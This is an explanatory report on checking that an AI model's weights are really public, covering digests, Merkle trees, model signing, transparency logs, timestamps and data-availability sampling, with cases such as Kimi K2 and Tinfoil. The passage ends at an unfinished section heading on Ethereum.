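# Checking by hardware and cryptography that an AI model's weights have been publicly released

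## What is being claimed when a model is said to be public?

An AI language model is stored as a set of files. These contain mostly weights, the numbers learned in training that, together with the model's architecture, determine what it computes. Some companies publish these files for anyone to download, while others keep them private and sell access to the running model. Checking that a model is public means establishing, without relying on the company's word, that the files are publicly available and that a given machine is running them. The tools come mostly from cryptography, which can tie a short string of characters to one exact file, and from processors that can report what software they have loaded.

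Kimi K2 Thinking is a model with a trillion weights from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anyone can download its files from Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking* page on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models. According to its change log, the American start-up Tinfoil (2026) also served the model from December 2025 to February 2026 through an API, an interface that takes text from a customer's program and sends text back. The customer sees only this text. In a post on its methods, Tinfoil (2026) asked whether customers are getting the exact weights that the publisher released, a silently compressed version, or one that handles less text at a time when traffic is heavy. Tinfoil built a tool, Modelwrap, so that its own customers could check, and wrote that it had seen no other provider offer so strong a guarantee.

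### Developers, operators and the copies they make

The developer of a model is whoever trains or modifies it, and so could publish it. The operator is whoever runs it, for its own use or for customers. Moonshot AI developed Kimi and also operates it through its own API, while Tinfoil only operated it.

During training, a developer periodically saves the weights, and each saved state is called a checkpoint. Anyone who has a checkpoint can fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data, usually a smaller set chosen for a purpose. The delta is the new weights minus the old ones. Someone who has the published base needs the delta, and nothing else, to rebuild the fine-tuned model.

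A model built on public weights can include substantial changes that are not public. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, launched a model named Composer 2 as its own work. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports that its executives then acknowledged starting from the open Kimi K2.5 and adding more training. The next version, Composer 2.5, has the same base. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists it as available only through Cursor's editor, and the additional training data as undisclosed. Outsiders can therefore download the base model but not the model that answers users.

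A quantised copy stores each weight in fewer bits to save space. According to Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests models, Moonshot AI released the earlier Kimi K2 Instruct in an 8-bit format at just over 1 TB and K2 Thinking in a 4-bit format at about 594 GB. Moonshot trained K2 Thinking for 4-bit storage, so the 594 GB version is the original, not a reduced copy. Other people then make smaller copies of the originals. Unsloth's *Kimi K2 Thinking* guide recommends a 360 GB version for home use, and Red Hat's *Kimi-K2-Instruct-quantized.w4a16* (2025) is a 4-bit copy of the older model. People reading the output may not notice the difference. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained text classifiers to tell four models from their own quantised copies, and the classifiers scored around 50%, about the same as guessing.

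"Open weights" and "open source" are different claims. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, defines an AI model as its architecture, its parameters and the code for running it. For a model to count as open source, its developer must also release the training code and describe the data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, all on terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share the result. An open-we release, as the Initiative describes it, leaves out the training code and training data, so outsiders cannot repeat the training. A restrictive licence can also keep a model from counting as open source. Young (2026), in *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?*, recalls that Meta released both weights and running code for its LLaMa model in 2023, but the Initiative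 objected because the licence restricted commercial reuse. Kimi K2 Thinking is an open-weight model by these definitions, and the programmer and blogger Simon Willison calls its modified licence "not quite open source" (Willison, *Kimi K2 Thinking*).

### How 32 bytes can stand for half a terabyte

A cryptographic hash function takes a sequence of bytes of any length and returns a short output called a digest. SHA-256, a common hash function, returns 32 bytes. Changing a single bit of the input gives an unrecognisably different digest. Nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same digest, or how to recover an input as complex as a model from its digest. Someone who has the right digest from a trusted source can therefore download the file from an untrusted one, hash it, and check that the digests match.

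A digest does not show who vouches for it, but a digital signature can. The holder of a secret key computes a signature over a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that this key signed this message. The signed message may still be false. A commitment is a short value that fixes a set of weights, so that its maker cannot later substitute others. A published digest can serve as a commitment even if the weights stay secret.

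A single digest of Kimi K2 would work, but checking any part of the file would mean reading all of it. A Merkle tree makes it possible to check one part without reading the rest. Tinfoil's tool cuts the packaged model into blocks of 4,096 bytes and hashes each one. Tinfoil gives the size of Kimi K2 as 554 GB. These are probably binary gigabytes, because 554 of them come to 595 billion bytes, almost exactly the size that others report for K2 Thinking. That makes about 145 million blocks, or about 135 million if a gigabyte is a billion bytes.

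Tinfoil explains the next step as joining neighbouring digests in pairs and hashing each pair. Each round halves the number of digests, and after 28 rounds one is left, the Merkle root. The tool actually builds a flatter tree. A 4 KB block holds 128 digests of 32 bytes, so each round divides the count by 128. About 145 million digests fill 1.13 million blocks. The digests of those blocks fill about 8,900 blocks, and the next round fills 70. The last 70 digests fit into a single block, whose digest is the root. The extra blocks add about 0.8% to the size of the package, which agrees with Tinfoil's measurement.

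To check one block of weights, a computer hashes it and compares the digest with the one stored a layer up, then hashes the block that holds that stored digest, and so on to the top. This means hashing five blocks, or 20 KB, instead of 595 GB. An attacker who alters one weight changes the digest of its block, and must then alter the block above to match, and so on up to the root, which the checker can compare with the one it already has. Linux can run this check automatically whenever a program reads from the disk. Tinfoil uses the component dm-verity, which works on whole disks. The Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity* page describes a similar component for single files, which makes any read of corrupted data fail.

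The values are public for some models. Tinfoil's *Model weights* page lists Google's Gemma 4 31B with a Hugging Face commit (the identifier of one exact state of the published files) that begins 419b2efe, a root that begins 0900ca6b, and a data size of 62,578,683,904 bytes (15,277,999 blocks). Anyone can download that commit, run the open-source tool and check whether they get the same root, provided they pack the files in the same way. Tinfoil's *modelwrap* (2026) documentation shows that the tool includes the model's name and version in the hashing, so the same weights under another name would have a different root.

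### Six claims

"This model is public" can mean any of six things, and each of them can be false while some of the others are true.

| Claim | What it asserts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | These bytes have this digest. | Someone hashes the bytes and gets a different digest. |
| Listing | The digest stood in a public record at a given time. | A faithful copy of the record from that time lacks the digest. |
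| Availability | Anyone could download the bytes. | The host turns a stranger away, or sends bytes with another digest. |
| Sufficiency | The files are enough to run the model. | A competent stranger with suitable machines cannot get the model to work from the files alone. |
| Use | This machine, or this answer, used those weights. | The machine loaded other bytes, or other weights produced the answer. |
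| Exclusivity | Nobody within a stated scope is using an unpublished model. | One unpublished model turns up in use within that scope. |

A claim that a model is public has to identify the exact weights, and a name may not be enough to do that. Tinfoil's catalogue went from Kimi K2 Thinking to K2.5 to K2.6 between December 2025 and April 2026, so "Kimi K2" could have meant any of those three sets of weights, or either of the two earlier Instruct releases. The catalogue now offers K3.1 Pro. A name can also leave unclear whose files are meant. The catalogue in Tinfoil's *Chat models* links its Llama 3.3 70B to a quantised copy published by Red Hat, not to Meta's own release. A customer can verify that the server runs Red Hat's files, but whether they count as "Llama 3.3 70B" depends on what one is prepared to call the same model. A digest cannot settle that, because the digest of a careful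 8-bit copy differs from the original's as completely as an unrelated model's does.

When a release is not sufficient to reproduce a model's results, the discrepancy can look like cheating. Even a complete weights file can be of little use to someone who lacks the right template for the model's input. A contributor to vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, tried to reproduce Moonshot AI's own results for Kimi K2 on a test of tool calls, the precisely formatted requests a model uses to operate other software. Moonshot's API had made 1,286 such calls in 4,000 requests without a formatting error. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that the first attempt on vLLM gave "shockingly different results". Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports widespread differences between the company's API and those of third parties, and traces a significant share of the odd benchmark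 scores users had sent in to wrong settings for how the model picks each next word. Willison blames the way laboratories publish models, which gives users "an opaque set of model weights plus loose instructions" for one platform if they are lucky.

A claim that a published model is in use can mean that a machine has loaded its weights or that a particular answer came from them. The first claim is weaker, because an operator can load the published weights and still send part of the traffic elsewhere. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes operators who might answer only a fraction of requests with a cheaper model, a substitution that cannot be detected from any single response.

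The best-known failure of the use claim involved Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Meta published its weights in April 2025, but a different model with nearly the same name took second place on LMArena, a site that ranks chatbots by users' votes. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the entry to please human voters. Meta's announcement did mention an "experimental chat version", but Willison missed this at first and later added a correction to *Initial impressions of Llama 4*. In an interview that Willison (2025) excerpted a few weeks later, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said that the released version ranked lower because it had no such tuning. Any check of the published files alone would have passed, even though a different model had earned the score.

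### What follows from what

Listing a model's digest in a record does not mean that its weights are available. Tinfoil's tool accepts private models as readily as public ones. The owner builds the package from secret weights and the root goes into the server's configuration, so users can confirm that they get the same model every time without ever seeing it. The root is 32 bytes in either case, and nothing in it shows whether an outsider could obtain the weights. The tool also packages models from "gated" pages, whose owners decide who may download. Even when the weights are public at first, a developer could list a digest in March and remove the download in June. Weights can also be available to everyone without being listed in any record, in which case the publisher can replace them later with little risk that anyone will be able to prove it.

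Nor does use imply that anything is public. The private model in Tinfoil's example satisfies the use claim perfectly.

Exclusivity is harder to establish because the other five claims don't bear on it, even together. OpenAI has published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, and Tinfoil serves the model. Even if the bytes match their digest, the digest is on record, anyone can download the files and run them, and Tinfoil's server uses exactly these files, OpenAI still sells access to GPT-5, whose weights it has not published. Narrowing the scope from the developer to the operator would not solve this, since proof about one server doesn't show what the operator's other servers are running. All five claims could hold for Kimi K2.5 on one of Cursor's machines while another ran Composer, an unpublished model that shares an ancestor with Kimi K2.5.

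Exclusivity is hard to confirm because it asserts an absence, whereas each of the other five claims concerns something that can be produced: a file, an entry in a record, a download, a working program or an answer. Confirming exclusivity requires knowing about every machine within the scope, including any that the operator has not mentioned. Its meaning also depends on the other claims. Someone has to decide whether "unpublished" means unlisted or unavailable, and whether a quantised copy of a published model counts as published. A fine-tune with a secret delta presumably does not count, since otherwise the claim would allow Composer.

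### Who wants such checks

Customers mostly care about which model is in use. Cai and colleagues explain that an operator might swap models to cut running costs or relieve a busy server, and might substitute a smaller model of the same family, a quantised copy, a fine-tuned variant or a model from another family. There is evidence that something like this happens, at least among disreputable sellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", resellers that offer access to well-known models without documenting where they get it, and found that experiments in 187 academic papers had used 17 of them. They tested 24 endpoints, each one model at one of three resellers, and 11 failed a test that tries to recognise a model by its answers. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through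 the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that such fingerprints support a conclusion about which model is running but do not prove it. With an open model, a customer would at least have a published digest to hold the operator to, and could begin to distinguish a swapped model from a badly configured one.

Regulators and evaluators have other reasons for checking. Some rules depend on whether a model is open. The European Union's AI Act, for example, exempts developers of certain openly released models from some paperwork. An official applying such a rule needs to know that the files are available and sufficient. Evaluators who test models for dangerous abilities need to establish identity and use, whether or not the model is open. Ammann and Dalrymple point out in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification* that without access to the model, an evaluator cannot be confident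 that a result came from that model or that the developer did not change it after the test.

Some people fear secret models as such. The writer who posts as andrekramermsc sees a real and growing risk of "disempowerment or authoritarian takeover", and has proposed that advanced chips run only models whose weights have been published. When pressed on how large an undertaking this would be, the writer suggested starting with an assurance that the model someone is running is the one its developer published. In the terms above, the full proposal needs exclusivity across every advanced chip, while the first step needs only identity, availability and use. Tinfoil already offers roughly this first step for the open models it serves.

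## How are a model's files identified and entered in a public record?

A digest identifies one exact sequence of bytes, but the same weights can be written as bytes in many ways. Many open models come in safetensors, a file format from Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *safetensors* documentation, a file begins with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header lists every tensor (a block of weights, such as one matrix from one layer) with its number format, shape and position, and the weights fill the rest of the file. The header can also contain free-form notes and end in extra spaces. Adding a note or a space changes the file's digest but not its weights.

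Other harmless changes have the same effect. A publisher might split the model into 60 files instead of 10, or put the tensors in another order. Converting the weights from bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, to 32 bits adds 16 zero bits to each number, which doubles the file size without changing any value. Conversely, a model can change while its weights stay the same. Small separate files hold its settings, vocabulary and input template, and editing the template can change the model's answers without changing the weight files or their digests.

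A single file on Hugging Face can have two digests. Hugging Face's *Xet History & Overview* says that the site records, for each large file, the SHA-256 digest of the contents, the file's size, and the size of the small pointer file that stands in for it in the repository. Files in Xet, the company's newer storage system, also have a Xet hash, which *An introduction to XET, Hugging Face's storage system (part 1)* (2026) describes as a Merkle-style hash over the digests of the file's chunks. The two values look unrelated, so a public record has to state the hashing method as well as the digest.

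### Hashing the files or hashing the weights

One remedy is to hash only the weights and leave out the descriptive fields stored with them, so that editing the description doesn't change the digest. The tool *llama-gguf-hash* does this and comes with llama.cpp, a program that runs models on ordinary computers. It computes a digest for each tensor and another for the whole model. If the overall digest doesn't match, the tensor digests show which tensors differ. The tool's default hash function is built for speed and doesn't protect against deliberate forgery, so anyone worried about tampering has to select SHA-256. A script in Ecosyste.ms' *GGUF Tools* listing sorts the fields before hashing them, so their order in the file doesn't matter, but its result will not match that of a standard file-hashing program.

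Sorting is a step towards a canonical form, a fixed way of writing something out so that equal contents always give equal bytes. *H-CRSPV* (2026), a research prototype for releases that include add-on weights, has strict rules for writing out its structured data. Names must be sorted, numbers must be whole and in base 10, and optional spaces are forbidden. Before computing a digest, a program that reads the data must reject duplicate names and numbers written any other way.

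This strictness matters because two programs may read the same file differently. If a file contains two tensors with the same name, one program might load the first and another the last, so a single digest would identify two different models. The safetensors format forbids duplicate names, but Hugging Face warns that some programs may not enforce this rule.

Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, avoid the file altogether and hash the weights once they are in the memory of the GPU, the processor that runs the model. Their main reason is speed. GPT2-XL, a small model by current standards with 1.6 billion weights, took 34 seconds to save and up to 26 seconds to hash on an ordinary processor. Sentry authenticated models up to 269 times faster than a baseline of that kind. It can also give each layer its own digest, which helps when further training has changed only some of the layers. One of its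 methods, lattice hashing, adds up the digests of the blocks M₁ to Mₖ:

LtHash(M₁, …, Mₖ) = h(M₁) + … + h(Mₖ) mod q

The function h turns each block into a list of numbers, its digest, and the digests are added number by number. Each digest also depends on the block's position, because otherwise two blocks could swap places without changing the sum. When one block changes, the developer subtracts its old digest from the sum and adds the new one, without reading the rest of the model.

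The digest of the files is the better starting point for checking a public release, because anyone who downloads the files can hash them with standard tools, and the digest covers every byte. However, harmless repackaging changes the digest just as tampering does, so it can cause false alarms. A canonical digest avoids those alarms, but everyone has to use the same rule and a correct program, and the digest omits whatever the rule omits, perhaps including the template. A record could hold both digests, but even the canonical one would not link a quantised copy to its original, because their stored numbers differ.

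### Signing a model

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a standard format for signing models, described in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025). The software comes from Sigstore, an OpenSSF project that provides signing tools and a public log. The software works today, although Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) page still classes it as "alpha".

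The tool hashes every file in the model's folder and writes a manifest, a list that pairs each file's path with its hash. The weights, settings and vocabulary go into one manifest, so an edited template would fail the check even if the weights were unchanged. The tool can hash whole files or pieces of files, but not yet individual tensors, so a repackaged copy of the same weights fails too. The tool then signs the manifest and puts the signature in a separate file, which leaves the model's files unchanged.

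A signature is useful only if people can connect its key with somebody. A developer can use its own long-lived key or certificate, but must then keep the key safe and replace it if it is stolen. Google (2025) argues that the average developer would not want this work. Sigstore's default method avoids it by using a new key for each signature. Trail of Bits' *We sign code now* (2022) lists the steps. The developer's computer creates a temporary key pair and obtains a token from an identity provider, such as Google or GitHub, which confirms who has logged in. The computer sends the token to Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, with proof that it holds the secret key. Fulcio returns a certificate that links the public key to the account.

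The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model, according to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*. The signature and certificate then go into Rekor, Sigstore's public log, and the developer uploads the model with the certificate and a proof of the log entry. To verify the model, a user names the account and identity provider they expect. The tool checks the signature, hashes the files again and compares the result with the signed manifest. The user has to learn the right account from another source, since a valid signature from an unfamiliar account proves very little.

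NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that since March 2025 the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, and calls NVIDIA the first major model hub to do so. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* tells users to download the model, the signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and then run the OpenSSF tool, but it does not include a check against a public log. Customers can therefore confirm that NVIDIA signed their files, but they would have no way to find out if NVIDIA had signed different versions for different customers.

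The signer may also not be the developer. NVIDIA illustrates its "Signed" badge with a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 that NVIDIA itself signed, so the customer still relies on NVIDIA to have taken the right files from Meta. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) raises the same problem with quantised copies. Whoever makes such a copy can sign it to prove where it came from, but a maker who had planted a backdoor could produce an equally valid signature.

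Hubs could also do the signing. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes a prototype on Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data. Kaggle signed each model during upload, under the uploader's identity on the site, and recorded each signing in Sigstore's log. This saves developers the work of signing, but it requires trusting the hub to identify its users correctly.

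Hugging Face's *2024 Security Feature Highlights* describes an older, optional scheme in which developers register a key and sign their commits, and Hugging Face marks those with valid signatures "Verified". *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits in only 132 of 63,182 model repositories (0.21%), though adoption may have grown since. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) reports that Hugging Face did not expose its users' public keys, so the researchers had to rely on the site's own verification results. If a developer hasn't signed, a downloader has only the SHA-256 digest that Hugging Face records.

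### How a transparency log works

A transparency log is a list that can only grow. Its operator arranges the entries as the blocks of a Merkle tree and signs the new root each time it adds entries. Anyone can then ask for two kinds of proof.

An inclusion proof shows that the log contains a particular entry. The operator sends the digests beside the path from the entry to the root, and the checker hashes them together with the entry's own digest, level by level, and compares the result with the signed root. Trail of Bits' 2022 example created an entry with index 6,052,228. In a log of that size the path has at most 23 steps, because 2²³ is about 8.4 million. The proof therefore contains at most 23 digests of 32 bytes each, or 736 bytes.

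A consistency proof shows that the operator has added to the log without changing or removing older entries. Suppose a user saved the root when the log had four entries, and it now has eight. The new root is the hash of two digests, one for entries 1 to 4 and one for entries 5 to 8. The first digest should be the root that the user saved. The operator sends the second, and the user hashes the saved root with it and compares the result with the new root. If the operator had altered entry 2 after the user saved the root, the two would not match. Other log sizes can require a few more digests.

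An operator could still cheat by showing two users different logs. Each log would be consistent with itself, so neither user would notice. Laurie notes in a draft of the standard for such logs that people can detect this efficiently by comparing roots and consistency proofs. But users rarely make this comparison, and an operator who controls a user's connection could keep showing that user the false log indefinitely.

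Independent witnesses are the usual remedy. Each witness stores the last root it signed, asks the operator for a consistency proof whenever the log grows, and signs the new root only if the proof is correct. Suppose there are n witnesses, and users accept a root only if at least k of them have signed it. Any two groups of k witnesses have at least 2k − n members in common. An honest witness never signs two conflicting histories, so an operator needs at least 2k − n dishonest witnesses to get both accepted. If users require signatures from four of five witnesses, for example, the operator needs at least three dishonest ones. Witnesses do not need to see a model or judge whether an entry is true.

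Readers of the log must judge its entries themselves, and a malicious entry will probably go unnoticed if nobody reads the log. *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, warns that entries are not trustworthy by default, because a thief who takes over a developer's account can sign with it. The company was preparing a program for production use that would alert developers to new signatures under their names, so that they could report any they did not make.

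Tinfoil already uses Sigstore's log for the models it serves. It writes the Merkle root of the weights into a configuration file in a public repository. An automated job computes what a server with this configuration should report about itself, signs the result and enters it in the log. The customer's software compares the logged values with the server's actual report. Tinfoil therefore can't give one customer different weights without leaving a new log entry or failing the check. Apple keeps a similar log of the software on its Private Cloud Compute servers.

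### Certificate Transparency

Web browsers have used such logs for years and will not connect to sites whose certificates lack evidence of logging. A certificate is a signed statement that a key belongs to a particular website. Browsers accept certificates from many companies, called certificate authorities, so one careless authority can endanger any site. DigiCert, itself an authority, traces the logs' history to 2011, when hackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and used it to issue false certificates for well-known sites.

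The answer was to record certificates in public logs. IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, the current standard, states that logs let others detect a bad certificate, especially the owner of the website it names, but do not prevent an authority from issuing one. According to the timeline on the Certificate Transparency project's site, the logs showed that the Chinese authority WoSign had backdated certificates and that the American company Symantec had wrongly issued thousands. The major platforms eventually stopped trusting Symantec.

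Google's *Certificate Transparency* document describes how its Chrome browser made logging compulsory in stages. From January 2015, Chrome required logging only for "extended validation" certificates, a premium kind. An unlogged one lost its special status, but visitors saw no warning. From June 2016, Chrome rejected new Symantec certificates that were not logged, and it extended the rule to all new certificates issued after 30 April 2018. Apple followed in October 2018. Firefox began enforcing logging in 2025, on desktop with version 135 (Keeler, 2025, *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*) and later on Android with version 145 (MDN, *Certificate Transparency*). DigiCert reports that Chrome's policy gave certificate authorities until 15 June 2026 to start logging every certificate themselves.

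Browsers check a certificate's signed timestamps instead of searching the logs, which keeps browsing fast. In each timestamp, a log operator promises to include the certificate, and Firefox essentially asks for two. Anyone who holds such a promise can later demand an inclusion proof. IETF's draft *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021) notes that an operator who can't supply one has produced evidence of its own misconduct. However, a false promise may be discovered only after the browser has connected.

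Someone also has to decide which logs to accept. Firefox derives its list from Chrome's, according to transparency.dev's *CT in Firefox*, so Google's choices affect both browsers. Because logs open and close, an old browser may not recognise the current ones and would reject valid certificates. *CAs are issuing broken certificates again* explains that Chrome, Firefox and Edge therefore stop enforcing the rule once they are 70 days out of date, so a user who never updates loses the protection.

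The scheme is good evidence that a rule to reject anything unlisted can work across billions of devices, if a few companies control the software that enforces it and can phase it in over several years. It applies only partly to AI models. The customer of a hosted model never receives the weights, so they can't examine them as a browser examines a certificate. A website's owner can also recognise a certificate that it never ordered, and a developer could likewise spot a false signature under its own name, but nobody is similarly placed to notice a model that its developer has left out of the log.

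### What a timestamp proves

WoSign, a certificate authority, could backdate its certificates because an authority writes the date on the certificates it issues. For a trusted timestamp, the developer relies on a separate timestamping service. The developer sends the service a digest of the file, but not the file itself, and the service adds the time and signs the digest and time together.

Suppose a developer has the digest of a model's weights timestamped on 1 March, an evaluator tests the model in April, and the developer publishes the weights in June. If the published files have the same digest, they existed in this form before the test, so the developer did not adjust them in response to the results. The separate use claim covers whether the evaluator tested these weights and not others.

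A timestamp proves only that the weights existed by a certain date, so they may be much older. To prove that a signature was made no earlier than a given day, the developer can include in the signed message a value nobody could have predicted, such as that day's root hash from a busy log.

A timestamped digest is not enough to prove who had the weights first, because it doesn't identify the developer. A rival who sees it could submit the same 32 bytes to another service within minutes. The developer can prevent this by hashing its name together with the digest of the weights, submitting only the result, and revealing both parts later. A rival who copied that value would be committing to the developer's name. A timestamp also doesn't show how many candidates there were, so a developer could timestamp a hundred checkpoints and later mention only the one that did best. A public log makes this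 harder to hide if every entry must include the developer's name, because others can count the entries.

Sigstore needs reliable timestamps because its certificates expire almost immediately. A user who checks a model a year later needs evidence that the developer signed it while the certificate was still valid.

### Logging a secret model

Like Tinfoil's packaging tool, Sigstore's tool works on secret models. It hashes a folder on the developer's own computer, and the log receives the signature and certificate but never the weights. Honest witnesses would sign the log's new root even if the weights were secret. The software also lets a company run a private copy of Sigstore's services, so the company could truthfully call a model "logged" when only its own staff can read the log.

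Certificate Transparency largely avoids this problem because a certificate is small enough for the log to hold in full. Models are far too large for that, so a log of models can hold only their digests. According to the IETF standard, logs of this kind could record any binary data, "subject to some kind of inclusion criteria". A successful download could be one of the criteria for a log of published models. Someone would then have to attempt the download before each entry was added, and again afterwards to check that the files were still available.

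## How can anyone check that the listed files can be downloaded and used?

Anyone can test availability by downloading the files. For a convincing result, several people with no ties to the developer or to one another should each download the model without an account or special permission and compare its digest with the listed one. Each should then sign a dated statement of what happened, including anything the host asked of them and the country and network they used, since a download that works in one place may fail in another. These statements are short enough to go into the same log as the digest.

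Downloading the files takes up most of the time a check needs. Tinfoil gives Kimi K2's size as 554 GB, which takes about 74 minutes to download at 1 Gbit/s and about 12 hours at 100 Mbit/s. (The calculations in this section take a gigabyte as a billion bytes. With binary gigabytes, file sizes and times are about 7% higher.) Hashing adds little time, because an ordinary processor can hash data at least as fast as a 1 Gbit/s connection delivers it. *Merkle-Tree-Based Verifiable Public Data Auditing for Cloud Object Storage Using Smart Contracts* (Tadi, Gopalachari and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that downloads stored files and checks them against a public Merkle root. A full audit of 10,000 files took 14.3 seconds, and downloading them alone took 13.5. The prototype labels each file intact, modified or missing, and it caught all 2,205 modified files and all 830 deleted ones without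 a false alarm.

*PDE-OBS* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for models that reconstruct physical quantities, such as heat or fluid flow, from partial measurements. The team's release report of 26 September 2026 records that 20,167 data files and 6,477 files in the model deposit were accessible without a login and matched their declared digests. The team does not accept a badge on a project's web page as evidence ("a README badge is not verification"). It also distinguishes access on the date of the check from permanent access, and does not report a complete run of the models from the downloaded copies.

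Xu and colleagues were checking their own release, so an outsider would still have to repeat the work, but the published lists of digests make that easy. Before publication, the team removed leftover training state and identifying details from the model files, which changed the digests. It published a table that links each original digest to the released one, but outsiders can't verify the link without the original files. A developer that timestamps a model before releasing it can avoid this problem by using the exact files it will release.

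### Why withholding is hard to prove

A failed download is much weaker evidence than a successful one. Most research on this problem concerns blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain jointly, adding records in blocks. Small devices called light clients keep only each block's short header, which includes a Merkle root of the contents. They rely on larger computers, called full nodes, to download the contents and warn them if a record breaks the rules. *Fraud and Data Availability Proofs* (Al-Bassam, Sonnino and Buterin, 2018) describes how a dishonest block producer could publish the header and withhold the contents. The full nodes then can't prove that a record is invalid, because they don't have it. A light client is in much the same position as someone who has a model's digest but not the model.

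A warning from the full nodes that data is missing wouldn't prove that the publisher withheld it, as Feist (2019) explains in *Primer on data availability checks*. Suppose an observer reports on Monday that a file won't download, and others try on Tuesday and get it. The publisher may have uploaded it only after the complaint, or it may have been there all along and the observer lied or had a bad connection. The people who arrive on Tuesday can't tell which happened, so they can't fairly punish the publisher or the observer. And if false alarms go unpunished, anyone can flood the system with them.

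A deadline helps somewhat. *Accountable Safety for Rollups* (2022) defines a block as unavailable to an observer who saw its header before one deadline and still hasn't seen its data by a later one. A similar rule for models might count a release as unavailable to any auditor who could not get the files within 48 hours of listing. Two honest auditors could reach different results, and both could be right about their own attempts. A publisher could also withhold the files for 47 hours and still meet the deadline. But if ten unrelated auditors try at times the publisher can't predict, and all ten fail, the publisher can't plausibly blame a bad connection.

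### Sampling a file instead of downloading it

Few people will download all 554 GB of Kimi K2 just to check that it is available. Requesting a few random blocks and checking them against the Merkle root would use much less data, but with an ordinary file this detects only large gaps. Kimi K2 has about 135 million blocks of 4,096 bytes. If one is missing, a random request has a 1 in 135 million chance of finding the gap, and 30 different requests have a 1 in 4.5 million chance. A tester would have to request half the file to have an even chance.

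One missing block can matter a great deal. Feist notes that 100 missing bytes are enough to hide a fraudulent payment in a blockchain. A model might well still work without a few thousand of its trillion weights, but losing the header of a safetensors file could make the whole file unreadable.

An erasure code solves the problem by adding blocks so that a fixed share of the total is enough to restore the file. The usual choice, the Reed-Solomon code, relies on the fact that two points determine a line. Suppose a file consists of two numbers, 3 and 5. The line with the value 3 at x = 0 and 5 at x = 1 is f(x) = 3 + 2x, which equals 7 at x = 2 and 9 at x = 3. The publisher releases 3, 5, 7 and 9. Anyone who gets two of these numbers and knows their positions can work out the line and recover the file.

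For a file of k blocks, the code uses a polynomial of degree at most k − 1, which any k points determine. The publisher extends the file to 2k blocks, and any k of those restore it. (The arithmetic takes place in a finite field, a number system with a fixed number of elements, so the values don't grow.) To make the file unrecoverable, a withholder must hide at least k + 1 of the 2k blocks, which is more than half. A random request then succeeds with a probability below 1/2, and for s independent requests

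P(all s succeed) < (1/2)ˢ

With 30 requests this is below 2⁻³⁰, or less than one in a billion. The tester downloads 30 blocks, each with a Merkle proof of 29 digests, about 150 KB in total. The number of requests needed for this confidence does not depend on the size of the file.

### What the calculation assumes

The publisher has to encode the file correctly. A dishonest publisher could fill the second half with random bytes and compute the Merkle root over the result. Every sampled block would match the root, but the extra blocks would not help restore the file. With the simple code, proving the fault requires as much data as the original file.

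Al-Bassam and colleagues make that proof smaller by arranging the blocks in a square. The publisher extends the rows and columns of the original m by m square to make a 2m by 2m square, and computes a Merkle root for each row and column. Anyone who finds a badly encoded row can prove it with m blocks from that row. For Kimi K2, m would be about 11,630, so the proof would contain 48 MB of blocks instead of 554 GB.

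This arrangement makes the file four times its original size, about 2.2 TB for Kimi K2, and each tester needs the roots of all rows and columns, another 1.5 MB. It also lets an attacker block recovery by hiding a smaller share of the file. *PANDAS* (2025), a network design for Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, uses a square of 512 by 512 cells, and an attacker can make it unrecoverable by hiding 257 by 257 of them, or about 25%. A request for a random cell then succeeds up to three times in four, so a tester needs about 73 requests instead of 30 to get the chance of a false pass below 2⁻³⁰.

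Alternatively, the system can make it impossible to encode the data incorrectly, as *Information Dispersal with Provable Retrievability for Rollups* (2021) mentions. Ethereum does this with polynomial commitments, which fix the polynomial so a tester can check that each block lies on it.

Sampling also needs many clients. *Foundations of Data Availability Sampling* (Hall-Andersen, Simkin and Wagner, 2024) gave the method its first formal definition, which requires that if enough clients accept, the data can be restored from their combined answers. One client's success proves little, because a malicious host could answer all of that client's requests and nobody else's. Al-Bassam and colleagues calculated that a block of 16,384 original pieces needs 1,811 clients who take 50 samples each.

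A large model would need a very large group of testers. With the simple code, the testers of Kimi K2 would have to collect 135 million different blocks out of 270 million. Because random requests overlap, this would take about 270 million × ln 2, or 187 million, requests. At 30 requests each, that is about 6.2 million testers. Larger blocks would reduce the number of testers but not the amount of data. Together, the testers would download about 768 GB, which is more than one person would download to get the whole model.

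The host must also be unable to answer selectively. Al-Bassam and colleagues describe a host that answers early requests but stops just before it has released enough blocks to restore the file, so the first testers all accept data that nobody can rebuild. They propose sending requests through a mix network, whose relays shuffle messages so that the host can't tell which requests come from the same tester. A model hub normally sees its visitors' network addresses and often their accounts, so it could treat some of them differently. Full downloads carry a similar risk, since a host could serve known auditors and turn strangers away. Auditors should therefore use ordinary connections and not announce their visits. But an auditor who has downloaded the whole model can at least pass it on to others.

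### Sampling in Ethereum

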